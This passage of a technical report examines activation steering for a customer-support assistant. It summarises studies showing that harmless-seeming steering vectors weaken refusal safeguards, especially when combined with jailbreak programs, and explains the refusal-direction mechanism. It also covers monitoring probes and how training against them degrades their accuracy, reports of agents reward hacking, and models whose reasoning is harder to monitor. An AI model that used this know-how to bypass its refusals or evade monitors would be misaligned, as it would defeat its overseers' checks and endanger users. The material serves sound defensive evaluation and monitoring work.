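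The forecast is also likely to miss most of the largest side effects. In the study, it flagged only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest tenth, though it got the direction of those right at least 90 per cent of the time. Looking for behaviours that are sensitive whichever behaviour someone steers was a more accurate way to find the largest effects. That requires a measured matrix, which the firm could take from the study only if it uses one of the three models studied.

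The firm could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first. A forecast of no change would not be a good reason to skip a test.

### What the firm still has to test itself

None of these studies tests a commercial steering product, and it is unclear whether anyone has published an independent test of one. The researchers built their own vectors on open-weight models, so their results neither confirm nor refute Goodfire's claims about Ember, such as that it made a model much harder to jailbreak without affecting performance. An outside team could steer with the SAEs that Goodfire published, but this would not test Ember's automatic choice of features and strengths.

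Most of the models were also small, with none above 14 billion weights outside *Steering off Course*. The share of inputs that move the wrong way could be quite different in a large model. The tasks were short too. Tan, Braun and their colleagues compared the logits of two fixed answers, and Ong and colleagues scored replies to single prompts. A support chat can last many turns, and Xenos and colleagues found that an ordinary steering vector became much less reliable over 20 turns.

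The firm can fill some of these gaps with a fairly simple test of its own. It can measure length without a judge by counting words. To check completeness, it could have support staff read 100 pairs of answers without telling them which answer in each pair came from the steered model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the staff find a missing step in four unsteered answers and 11 steered ones, while a language model given the same task finds missing steps in five unsteered answers and six steered ones. That would mean the language model overlooks many of the omissions that steering causes. The firm should then have people check the steered answers, including some from the later turns of long chats.

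## How steering can weaken a model's safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Steering can undo part of this training even when its purpose is harmless. For example, a vector made to tidy formatting can lead a model to answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. The support firm might get the short answers it wants and see nothing wrong in its ordinary chats, but still put a less safe assistant online.

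Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They use this term even for undisguised requests, so "harmful-answer rate" is clearer.

### Vectors for compliance and for formatting

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who steers a model to make it more useful, and attackers who can send prompts but cannot see or change the steering. The researchers tested two vectors, both built from harmless requests, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The first, a compliance vector, was intended to stop the models refusing harmless requests. The second made the models answer in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read.

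Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma refused 18 of 100 harmless requests before compliance steering and one after it. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then sent the models 400 openly harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0 to 11.5 per cent, or 46 requests. Both vectors raised the rate in all three models.

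The JSON figure is more worrying for most deployers because a file format has no obvious connection with refusal. A compliance vector acts on refusal directly, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. The compliance figure may also be higher than necessary. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers set that vector's strength partly to get a low refusal rate on harmful questions, and a careful deployer would try to keep that rate high.

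Xiong and colleagues also used three published programs, CoP, PAIR and TAP, that reword a harmful request until the model answers it. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave harmful answers.

| Attack | Requests | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

Steering made every attack more successful, but the JSON vector's effect under PAIR and TAP was a difference of two or three requests, which could be due to chance. The CoP results are less likely to be due to chance, but they also show that Llama 2, a model from 2023, was already easy to break without steering.

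The measured drop in refusals depends on which judge is used. On another set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25 per cent according to one automated judge and 86 per cent according to a second judge. After compliance steering, the refusal rate fell by 14 percentage points by the first judge's ratings and by 56 by the second's.

### Personality vectors on six models

In a broader audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues tested nine vectors for traits and attitudes, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used 100 harmful requests, first as plain text and then with two simple attacks that add fixed wording to each request.

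The paper's best-known results, given in the caption of its opening figure, are for Qwen 14B. Without steering or an attack, the model gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42 per cent, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80 per cent. The increase from steering alone was unusually large. According to the results section, steering without an attack typically changed the rate by less than 15 points.

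Without steering, the attacks produce harmful answers much less than 80 per cent of the time. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later tested unsteered Qwen 14B under seven conditions, including both attacks, and its harmful-answer rate never exceeded 21 per cent. They used a different judge, so the comparison is approximate.

Some vectors made the models safer. Across the audit, the largest decrease in the harmful-answer rate was 50 percentage points, and the largest increase was 57. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, which seems natural for traits that make a model more agreeable. But steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights or coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. A deployer therefore can't tell from a vector's name whether it will weaken the safeguards.

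Vectors that reduced harmful answers could also cause needless refusals. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. The main explanation for weakened safeguards is that a steering vector can point partly opposite to this direction, so adding the vector also weakens refusal.

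In an invented example, let the refusal direction be r = (0, 1, 0) and the firm's brevity vector v = (2, −0.5, 0). The cosine similarity between them is:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖) = −0.5 / 2.06 = −0.24

Each unit of steering strength lowers the refusal reading by 0.5. Suppose a harmful request produces a reading of 1.2 and the model refuses whenever the reading is above 0.5. Steering at a strength of 1 lowers the reading to 0.7, so the model still refuses. A jailbreak that also lowers the reading by 0.5 fails on its own for the same reason, but the two together lower it to 0.2, and the model answers. This would explain why a steered model can look safe on plain harmful requests but answer them when a weak attack is added. Goyal and Daumé saw this pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing harmless requests.

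Li and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how fast the harmful-answer rate rose with each vector's steering strength. They then fitted a straight line to predict this from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Under one of the two attacks, similarity accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen 3B. With plain requests, it accounted for 61 to 92 per cent across all six.

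These correlations are strong, but each rests on only nine vectors. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive, because the fitted line was steepest for Qwen 32B. In that model, a cosine 0.1 lower went with a rise of about 19 extra points per unit of strength. But the average change under the same attack was 20.6 points in the 14B model and only 12.7 in the 32B model, so a larger model isn't always affected more.

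The correlation alone doesn't prove that the overlap causes the damage, so Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each vector before steering, just as the support firm could remove politeness from its brevity vector. This shrank the safety effect by an average of 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models and 11 per cent in the smallest. If the overlap were the whole cause, the effect should have disappeared.

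This confirms that the overlap causes some of the damage, but most of the effect remains unexplained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, and that later layers may recreate the part the researchers removed. The strong correlation is consistent with the first explanation, because a vector that opposes r may usually oppose the related directions too.

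### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues had earlier found, in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), that steering models with either random vectors or SAE features could weaken refusal. This result is harder to explain through overlap alone, because a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 in size with any given direction, and so has almost no component along r.

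Steering probably also weakens safeguards because refusal is fragile and many kinds of disturbance can disrupt it. Li and Kasneci's results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. Under most of the attacks, steering in either direction made the model less safe. If overlap were the only cause, reversing a harmful vector should have made it safer. The two Qwen models they tested behaved more as overlap would predict.

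The studies also differ in purpose. Xiong and colleagues point out that Korznikov and colleagues were investigating how steering could break a model's safety, not trying to improve a product, and did not combine steering with jailbreaks. The Korznikov result still matters to the support firm because it shows that a low cosine with the refusal direction is not enough evidence that a vector is safe.

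### The first words of the answer

Xiong and colleagues propose a second explanation, which concerns when the model decides to refuse. A refusal usually begins with words such as "I'm sorry", and each later token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(first few tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first few)

If safety training mostly affects how a model begins its answer, steering can weaken that training just by making an apologetic opening less likely. Once the answer has begun in a helpful tone, or with the opening bracket of a JSON object, the model tends to continue in the same way.

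To test this, the researchers collected 125 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. They compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of these answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all tokens of p · log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. If steering changed the probabilities of two possible openings to an answer from 90 and 10 per cent to 50 and 50, D would be 0.37. Later in the answer, a change from 60 and 40 per cent to 58 and 42 would give a D of less than 0.001.

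In Llama 3 and Gemma, the divergence with both the compliance and JSON vectors was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. Steering therefore changed the predictions most at the opening, but this doesn't show that the changed opening causes the harmful answer. A direct test would steer only the opening in one run and only the rest in another, then compare the rates of harmful answers.

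The paper's third test is weaker. The researchers compressed Llama 3's activations into a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. After steering with either the compliance or the JSON vector, about 60 per cent of the harmful requests landed on the harmless side. Yet according to one of the judges, compliance steering reduced this model's refusals by 14 points and JSON steering by only 2. Because the map shows a similar shift for two vectors with such different effects on refusal, it is a poor guide to safety, and Xiong and colleagues themselves call it illustrative.

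The two main explanations are compatible. Pushing activations away from the refusal direction could be what makes an apologetic opening less likely.

### From one narrow harm to many

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can have the same effect. Their vectors captured what models had learned from harmful training data, so they did not serve a harmless purpose.

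The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer. The "fine-tuned" models had been trained on insecure code, and the "steered" ones were the original models with a vector derived from that training applied.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
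| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In all six models, steering weakened safeguards more than the fine-tuning it was derived from. On Qwen3.5 27B, it weakened them in all 16 categories across two collections of requests, from malware to financial advice. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. When giving harmful answers, the fine-tuned models often drifted off topic into code, while the steered models stayed closer to the question.

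Very strong steering reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero, but only because the answers became incoherent. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. A deployer who looks only at the rate of harmful answers could wrongly conclude that the model had become safe again.

Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors generalised little from one domain to another. Cao and colleagues, whose result differs, suggest that the disagreement comes from the vectors used. In a control experiment, vectors derived from training on secure code did not produce a comparable rise in harmful answers. Both findings can therefore be true, and neither shows that steering in general causes broad misalignment.

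The tests are also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both collections consist of openly harmful requests, so a high score means that the model has stopped refusing. The paper's appendix explains that in the original work on emergent misalignment, models gave disturbing answers to innocent, open-ended questions while often still refusing harmful requests. The paper's main results are strong evidence that a vector from one narrow domain can weaken refusal in many others, but weaker evidence that it changes a model's values.

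A brevity vector the firm builds from its own support chats is unlikely to contain anything similar. The study is more relevant to a deployer who downloads someone else's vector and knows only its label.

### Repairing the vector

Since removing the known refusal direction helps only a little, Li and Kasneci let an optimiser find a better direction to remove. It looks for the direction whose removal best preserves refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. The steered behaviour may change only slightly, and refusals of harmless requests may not increase. The optimiser minimises:

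L = L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂)

- L_safety measures how much less likely refusals of harmful requests become.
- L_effect measures how far the repaired vector's effect departs from the original one.
- L_false measures the increase in refusals of harmless requests.
- ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits on the last two quantities.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties that grow whenever the optimiser breaks a limit and shrink when it keeps within it.

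During this search, the method measures the probabilities of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens, where refusals usually begin, so it never has to generate full answers.

The researchers tested vectors for three traits: corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers across plain requests and six attacks, with the highest rate for any single combination of trait and attack in brackets.

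| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction brought the average rate below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. It also worked against three attacks that were not used in the optimisation. The rate can fall below the unsteered level because the optimiser keeps lowering L_safety after it has restored the model's normal refusals.

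On average, the repaired vectors changed the intended behaviour 88 per cent as much as the originals did on Qwen 14B, and slightly more than the originals did on the other two models. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

Both limits were necessary. Without them, the repaired corrigibility vector almost eliminated Llama's harmful answers, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by 50 points. A deployer who tested only on harmful requests would have judged this version the best.

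This is the most convincing repair so far, though the models had at most 14 billion weights. The support firm would also need a collection of harmful requests and a separate optimisation for its brevity vector. (Li and Kasneci call their method CAST, which is also the name of Lee and colleagues' unrelated method for conditional steering.)

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler repair on Llama 3 8B. They added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to build the compliance vector, so that it would favour answering only harmless requests. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 36 to 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the unsteered model. Under the CoP attack, the rate fell from 93 to 76 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the unsteered model.

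This repair looks almost complete, but it is unclear whether the repaired vector still did anything useful. The model refused two of 100 harmless requests without steering, none with the original vector and one with the repaired vector. Goyal and Daumé also added examples of this kind to their data but saw no consistent benefit. The firm could try the method cheaply, but would then have to measure both brevity and refusals again.

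### Steering only some of the tokens

Another approach is to steer only the tokens that don't already show the wanted behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used this to make models honest when a malicious system prompt contained instructions to deceive. In one kind of test, the model had made a mistake in earlier work, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asked about it.

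The researchers trained a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest answers. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v, and its decision boundary is a threshold m. For each token, the software computes the honesty reading ρ = h · v. If ρ is at least m, it changes nothing. Otherwise it uses one of two methods. The target method clamps the reading to a value s that is typical of honest answers. The mirror method reflects the reading across the threshold, so a token just below it moves only a little:

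h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The table compares both with ordinary steering in an invented case where m = 2, s = 5, α = 1 and ordinary steering adds 3.5 to every reading.

| Honesty reading before | Ordinary steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 3 |

On Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty, but they differed more in their side effects. Ordinary steering lowered Llama's results on all three capability tests, which covered knowledge, general instructions and multi-turn conversation. The mirror method preserved capability best, and the target method did nearly as well except when it steered Llama towards honesty. In that model, much ordinary text fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the software kept correcting answers that needed no correction. The mirror and target methods also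 caused less repetition in long conversations than ordinary steering did.

The same honesty vector, taken from a Llama model before fine-tuning, still worked after the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The vector raised the score to 79.4 per cent with the target method and 74.6 per cent with the mirror method.

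These results show that steering can correct one kind of bad behaviour with little loss of ability. Herbster and colleagues leave to future work whether selective steering preserves refusals. If the firm applied its brevity vector only to wordy tokens, it would change fewer activations, but it would still push those tokens away from refusal if the brevity and refusal directions overlapped. Those tokens could easily include the first ones in an answer.

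### Filtering the features on offer

Goodfire took a different precaution with Ember, its former steering service. It removed harmful features from the list so that customers could not turn them up. This is a sensible barrier to deliberate misuse and requires no work from customers, but it also prevents them from turning those features down or using them to detect harmful text.

The filter doesn't address the problem that Xiong and colleagues found, because a feature for JSON or concise answers has a harmless label and would stay on the list even if its direction overlapped with refusal. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest the same gap. To close it, a supplier would have to steer with each remaining feature and count how many harmful requests the model then answers. Even this would not cover every setting, because customers can combine features and choose their strengths.

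Ember's conditional refusal steering might have offset some of the damage, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested it with an ordinary style feature. A customer who turned up Ember's "conciseness" feature would still have needed to check the model's refusals at the strength they planned to use.

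## Approving, documenting and monitoring a steered model

The support firm now has a vector that shortens answers, test results, and good reason to worry that the steered assistant may answer requests it used to refuse. Someone has to decide whether to put the assistant online. The firm should set its limits before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose limits the model has already met.

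### The safety check

Suppose the firm will accept a rise of at most 2 percentage points in the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. All the numbers in this check are invented. The firm sends 300 harmful requests to the unsteered assistant and gets 6 harmful answers, or 2 per cent. It sends 300 comparable requests to the steered assistant and gets 18, or 6 per cent. The rise is 4 points, but another 600 requests would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much:

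standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests. With shares of 0.02 and 0.06 and 300 requests each, the standard error is about 1.6 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 7 points. The lower end is above zero, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is far above the limit, so the firm blocks the release.

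The firm could more easily misread a less clear result. If the steered assistant had given 9 harmful answers, the rise would be 1 point, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The firm would not have shown that it meets its limit of 2 points, because the data are compatible with a rise of 3.5. Many people would nonetheless report "no significant difference" and release the model. With ten times as many requests and the same rates of harmful answers, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points. Steering would then almost certainly increase harmful answers, but by less than the firm had decided to accept.

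An assistant that gives no harmful answers in 300 independent test requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that receives 1,000 harmful requests a year would answer about ten of them. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent, the firm would need about 3,000 test requests without a failure.

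After a blocked release, the firm will probably lower the strength or repair the vector and test again. It should use new requests for each test and count its attempts, because a vector whose true effect is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one test by luck and a 22 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The firm should also use the same judge for both versions and have a person read every answer that the judge calls harmful, since automated judges can disagree widely about what counts as a refusal.

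Besides the safety condition, the firm would set limits for missing steps, for answers that get longer and for factual errors. It would also compare the steered assistant with an unsteered one given a good prompt asking for 120 words. If the prompt works as well, the firm has no reason to accept any added risk from steering.

### The release record

A steering vector is stored as a file of a few thousand numbers. Someone who finds the file a year later can't tell from the numbers which model it belongs to or whether a positive strength makes answers shorter or longer. The firm therefore needs a record that would let another engineer reproduce the steered assistant exactly. The example entries below are invented.

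| Entry | What the firm writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version, chat format, 16-bit weights |
| Vector | File name and checksum; scaled to length 1; positive means shorter |
| Place | Residual stream after layer 14, generated tokens only |
| Strength | 0.15 times the length of each activation |
| Data source | 400 pairs of long and short answers that staff wrote from old chats, with customers' details removed |
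| Conditions of use | English support chats; off for installation questions |
| Surroundings | Version of the system prompt and of the serving software |
| Test results | Length, missing steps, factual errors and harmful answers, with the date, the number of cases and the judge |
| Switching off | Strength to zero, then discard the stored keys and values of open conversations |
| People | Who approved the release, and who may switch steering off at night |

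A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file. The serving software can compare the checksums of the model and the vector with those in the record and refuse to start if they don't match.

The written procedure for switching steering off is worth rehearsing, because the key-value cache can keep an open conversation partly steered afterwards. An engineer can rehearse it on a test server by switching steering off mid-chat, following the procedure and checking that the model's logits match those of the unsteered model. The firm also needs to have the unsteered assistant ready to take over, with a tested prompt.

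### When an approval expires

Test results apply only to the combination of model and steering method that the firm tested. The most obvious change is a new model version, where the results may not hold because retraining can move a steering direction, and methods that steer one model well often fail on another.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, is easier to overlook. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round the weights, and the small errors pass through every layer. In an earlier invented example, the model refused whenever its refusal reading was above 0.5, and steering lowered the reading for one harmful request from 1.2 to 0.7. Suppose quantisation alone would lower it by 0.25, to 0.95. The model still refuses after either change alone, but both together lower the reading to 0.45 and the model answers, a failure that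 testing each change separately would miss.

A new system prompt matters for a similar reason. If a manager adds "keep it short" to a prompt written for longer answers, the instruction and the vector both push towards shorter answers, and the assistant may start to leave out steps. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that a vector transfers less well when the new prompt changes how the unsteered model behaves.

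An old vector may well pass a retest, in which case the firm doesn't need to rebuild it. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, still worked on a fine-tuned version of the model. To limit testing, the firm can run a short test of a few hundred support questions and harmful requests after every change, and repeat the full check only when the model or the quantisation changes. The short test can reveal a large failure, but 300 requests are too few to rule out a small one.

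### Monitoring live conversations

Customers will send messages that nobody thought to test, so the firm also has to monitor the assistant in use. A probe can do this with little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied probes for detecting jailbreaks. Their linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

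Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, drawing on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The paper describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes needed varied training data to generalise broadly. Google got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing them with a language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

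An invented example shows why the pairing helps. Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's million requests a year are harmful. A probe catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. That makes 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real. The firm then passes every alarm to a language model that confirms 95 per cent of the real ones and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones. Staff receive about 1,055 alarms, of which 81 per cent are real.

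| Invented example | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Judging cost at $0.002 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 900 | 9,990 | $0 |
| Probe, then language model | 855 | 200 | $22 |
| Language model on everything | 950 | 19,980 | $2,000 |

The second stage misses 45 real cases but keeps the workload small enough for people to handle. Having the language model check everything would catch more real cases, but it would cost about 90 times as much and produce far more false alarms.

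Probes make some errors that would look silly to a person. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a probe that classed collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes. A support firm should likewise expect alarms about customers who want to "kill" a frozen process. The post's probe also gave lower readings when serious subjects were joked about, and made errors on serious content inside a harmless context. It consistently underestimated the stakes compared with labels from GPT-4o, so a reading of 0.8 should not be taken as an 80 per cent probability. Here too, a probe followed by a language model did better than either alone.

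### Goodfire's monitors

Goodfire already had a detector for personal data running at Rakuten when it published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), a study of AI agents that satisfy the scoring of a task without doing what the developer wanted. The researchers found a direction for this behaviour in the models' activations by taking a difference in means from simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, which is a good sign because the text fits the concept without being about an AI agent.

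Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agents' chains of thought, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three common tests for agents. That range may overstate how often the models cheated, because Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model can do without cheating, as well as copying a solution from memory.

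In October 2026 Goodfire brought a monitoring system to Baseten, the hosting company. Press summaries of the launch give two different sets of performance figures, so a buyer should ask Goodfire for the cost per million tokens and for the detection and false-alarm rates, measured at the same threshold on the same data. The buyer needs both rates because a probe that flags every input would have a perfect detection rate.

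If the firm moves to a reasoning model, it can also run the probe on the chain of thought. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues apply a probe at every token the model generates and track how the probability of a concept changes during the reasoning. They do this because the written reasoning doesn't always match what the model finally does.

That mismatch may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI reported a less monitorable chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. He argues that this makes monitoring activations directly more urgent. His team works on such methods and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic has little to gain from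 reporting that its newest model is harder to monitor.

### Whether the probe survives the steering

A probe trained on the unsteered model may give wrong readings on the steered one. Steering shifts a linear probe's reading by α times the dot product of v and the probe's weights. Suppose the shift is −0.6 and the alarm goes off at a reading of 1. A harmful message that gave a reading of 1.4 before steering now gives 0.8, so it no longer sets off the alarm.

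If the steering strength were fixed and the probe were at the steering layer, every reading would shift by the same 0.6, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct for it. The firm instead scales the strength to the length of each activation, so the shift varies from token to token. In later layers, non-linear functions change the readings in ways that no single correction can undo.

The firm can avoid most of the problem by placing its probe before the layer it steers. Its vector acts after layer 14 and only on generated tokens, so a probe at layer 12 reads activations that the vector has not directly changed, in both the customer's message and the answer. Steering still affects those activations indirectly, because the model reads back its own shorter answers. Rakuten goes further by having its detector read a second, unsteered model, but the firm would have to pay to run that model.

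However, a probe before layer 14 can't detect how the brevity vector affects later layers. If steering causes the model to answer a harmful request, the activations in the early layers may be unchanged. The probe can still detect the harmful request, but the firm needs another check, such as a language model that reads the finished text, to detect a harmful answer.

When Fel and colleagues trained models against a probe, the probe lost accuracy, and new probes recovered nearly all of the loss. Their training rewarded the model for lowering the probe's readings. Steering with a brevity vector involves no such reward, so it may reduce accuracy less. The firm can measure the loss by running the probe on the same labelled messages with and without steering. If the probe catches 270 of 300 harmful messages without steering and 240 with it (again invented figures), the firm should retrain the probe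 on steered activations or move it to an earlier layer.

### Who answers for the result

A customer who loses data because a shortened answer left out a warning will complain to the firm that deployed the steered model, even if someone else published the model or the vector. A supplier can reduce the risk. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed harmful features, let safety researchers apply for access to them, and filtered its API's inputs and outputs. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to provide such filters itself.

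The EU AI Act assigns legal duties by role. Roughly, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its work. One company can be both. The support firm built its assistant on someone else's model and runs it under its own name, so it is probably the assistant's provider whether or not it steers the model.

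A company that became the provider of the underlying general-purpose model would have further duties, such as preparing technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that modifying such a model makes a company its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

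Applying this threshold to steering is an inference. Running text through a model takes about two operations per weight and token, so running 500 examples of 300 tokens through a model with 8 billion weights takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is about 14 million times less than a third of 10²³, so by this measure the brevity vector would not make the firm the model's provider. But compute is a poor measure of what steering does, because a vector that removes refusals takes just as little compute and can greatly change the model's risks. The Commission also calls its threshold indicative, so a deployer should not treat being under it as a guarantee.

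A different rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
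- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The definition does not depend on compute, so it seems that a recruiter who steers a bought-in hiring tool towards harsher judgements could become its provider, even if the vector took only a minute to compute. The support firm's router assistant is not on the high-risk list, but if the firm started using it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the new purpose could make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not it steered the model.

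### What users should know

Users of Golden Gate Claude knew the model had been altered because they clicked a bridge icon to reach it, but customers of a steered product usually have no such clue. The EU AI Act generally requires the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty applies whether or not the system has been steered.

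If a firm uses a steering vector to make answers shorter, a detailed technical notice would help few customers. A button that shows the full answer would be more useful, and the firm could produce that answer by turning steering off for one request.

A model's internal representations can also be used for commercial influence. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a demonstration by Goodfire's Mark Bissell in which Ember monitored a "beverages" feature. When the feature's activity passed a threshold, Ember inserted a prompt telling the model to advertise Coca-Cola. Goodfire called this dynamic prompting. It is not steering as this report uses the term, because Ember reads the activations and then changes the text.

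A customer who reports spilling coffee on a router and one who mentions a drinking problem might both trigger the same advertisement. Neither would know why the subject had come up. The answer should at least label the advertisement as such and name whoever paid for it. EU consumer law already treats hidden commercial intent as misleading if it is likely to affect what a customer decides to buy.

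An auditor can find an inserted prompt in a log. If a company instead added a vector that made the model recommend one brand more often, the log would contain only ordinary-looking answers, and an outsider would need the release record or the activations to detect the interference. A company that steers recommendations should therefore tell users which products the steering favours and keep a record of the vector, its strength and the dates of use.

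A probe that logs when a customer is losing patience creates information about that person, and EU data protection law applies if the firm can link the log to the customer's account. The firm should explain in its privacy notice what it infers and how long it keeps the readings, and should delete those it doesn't need.
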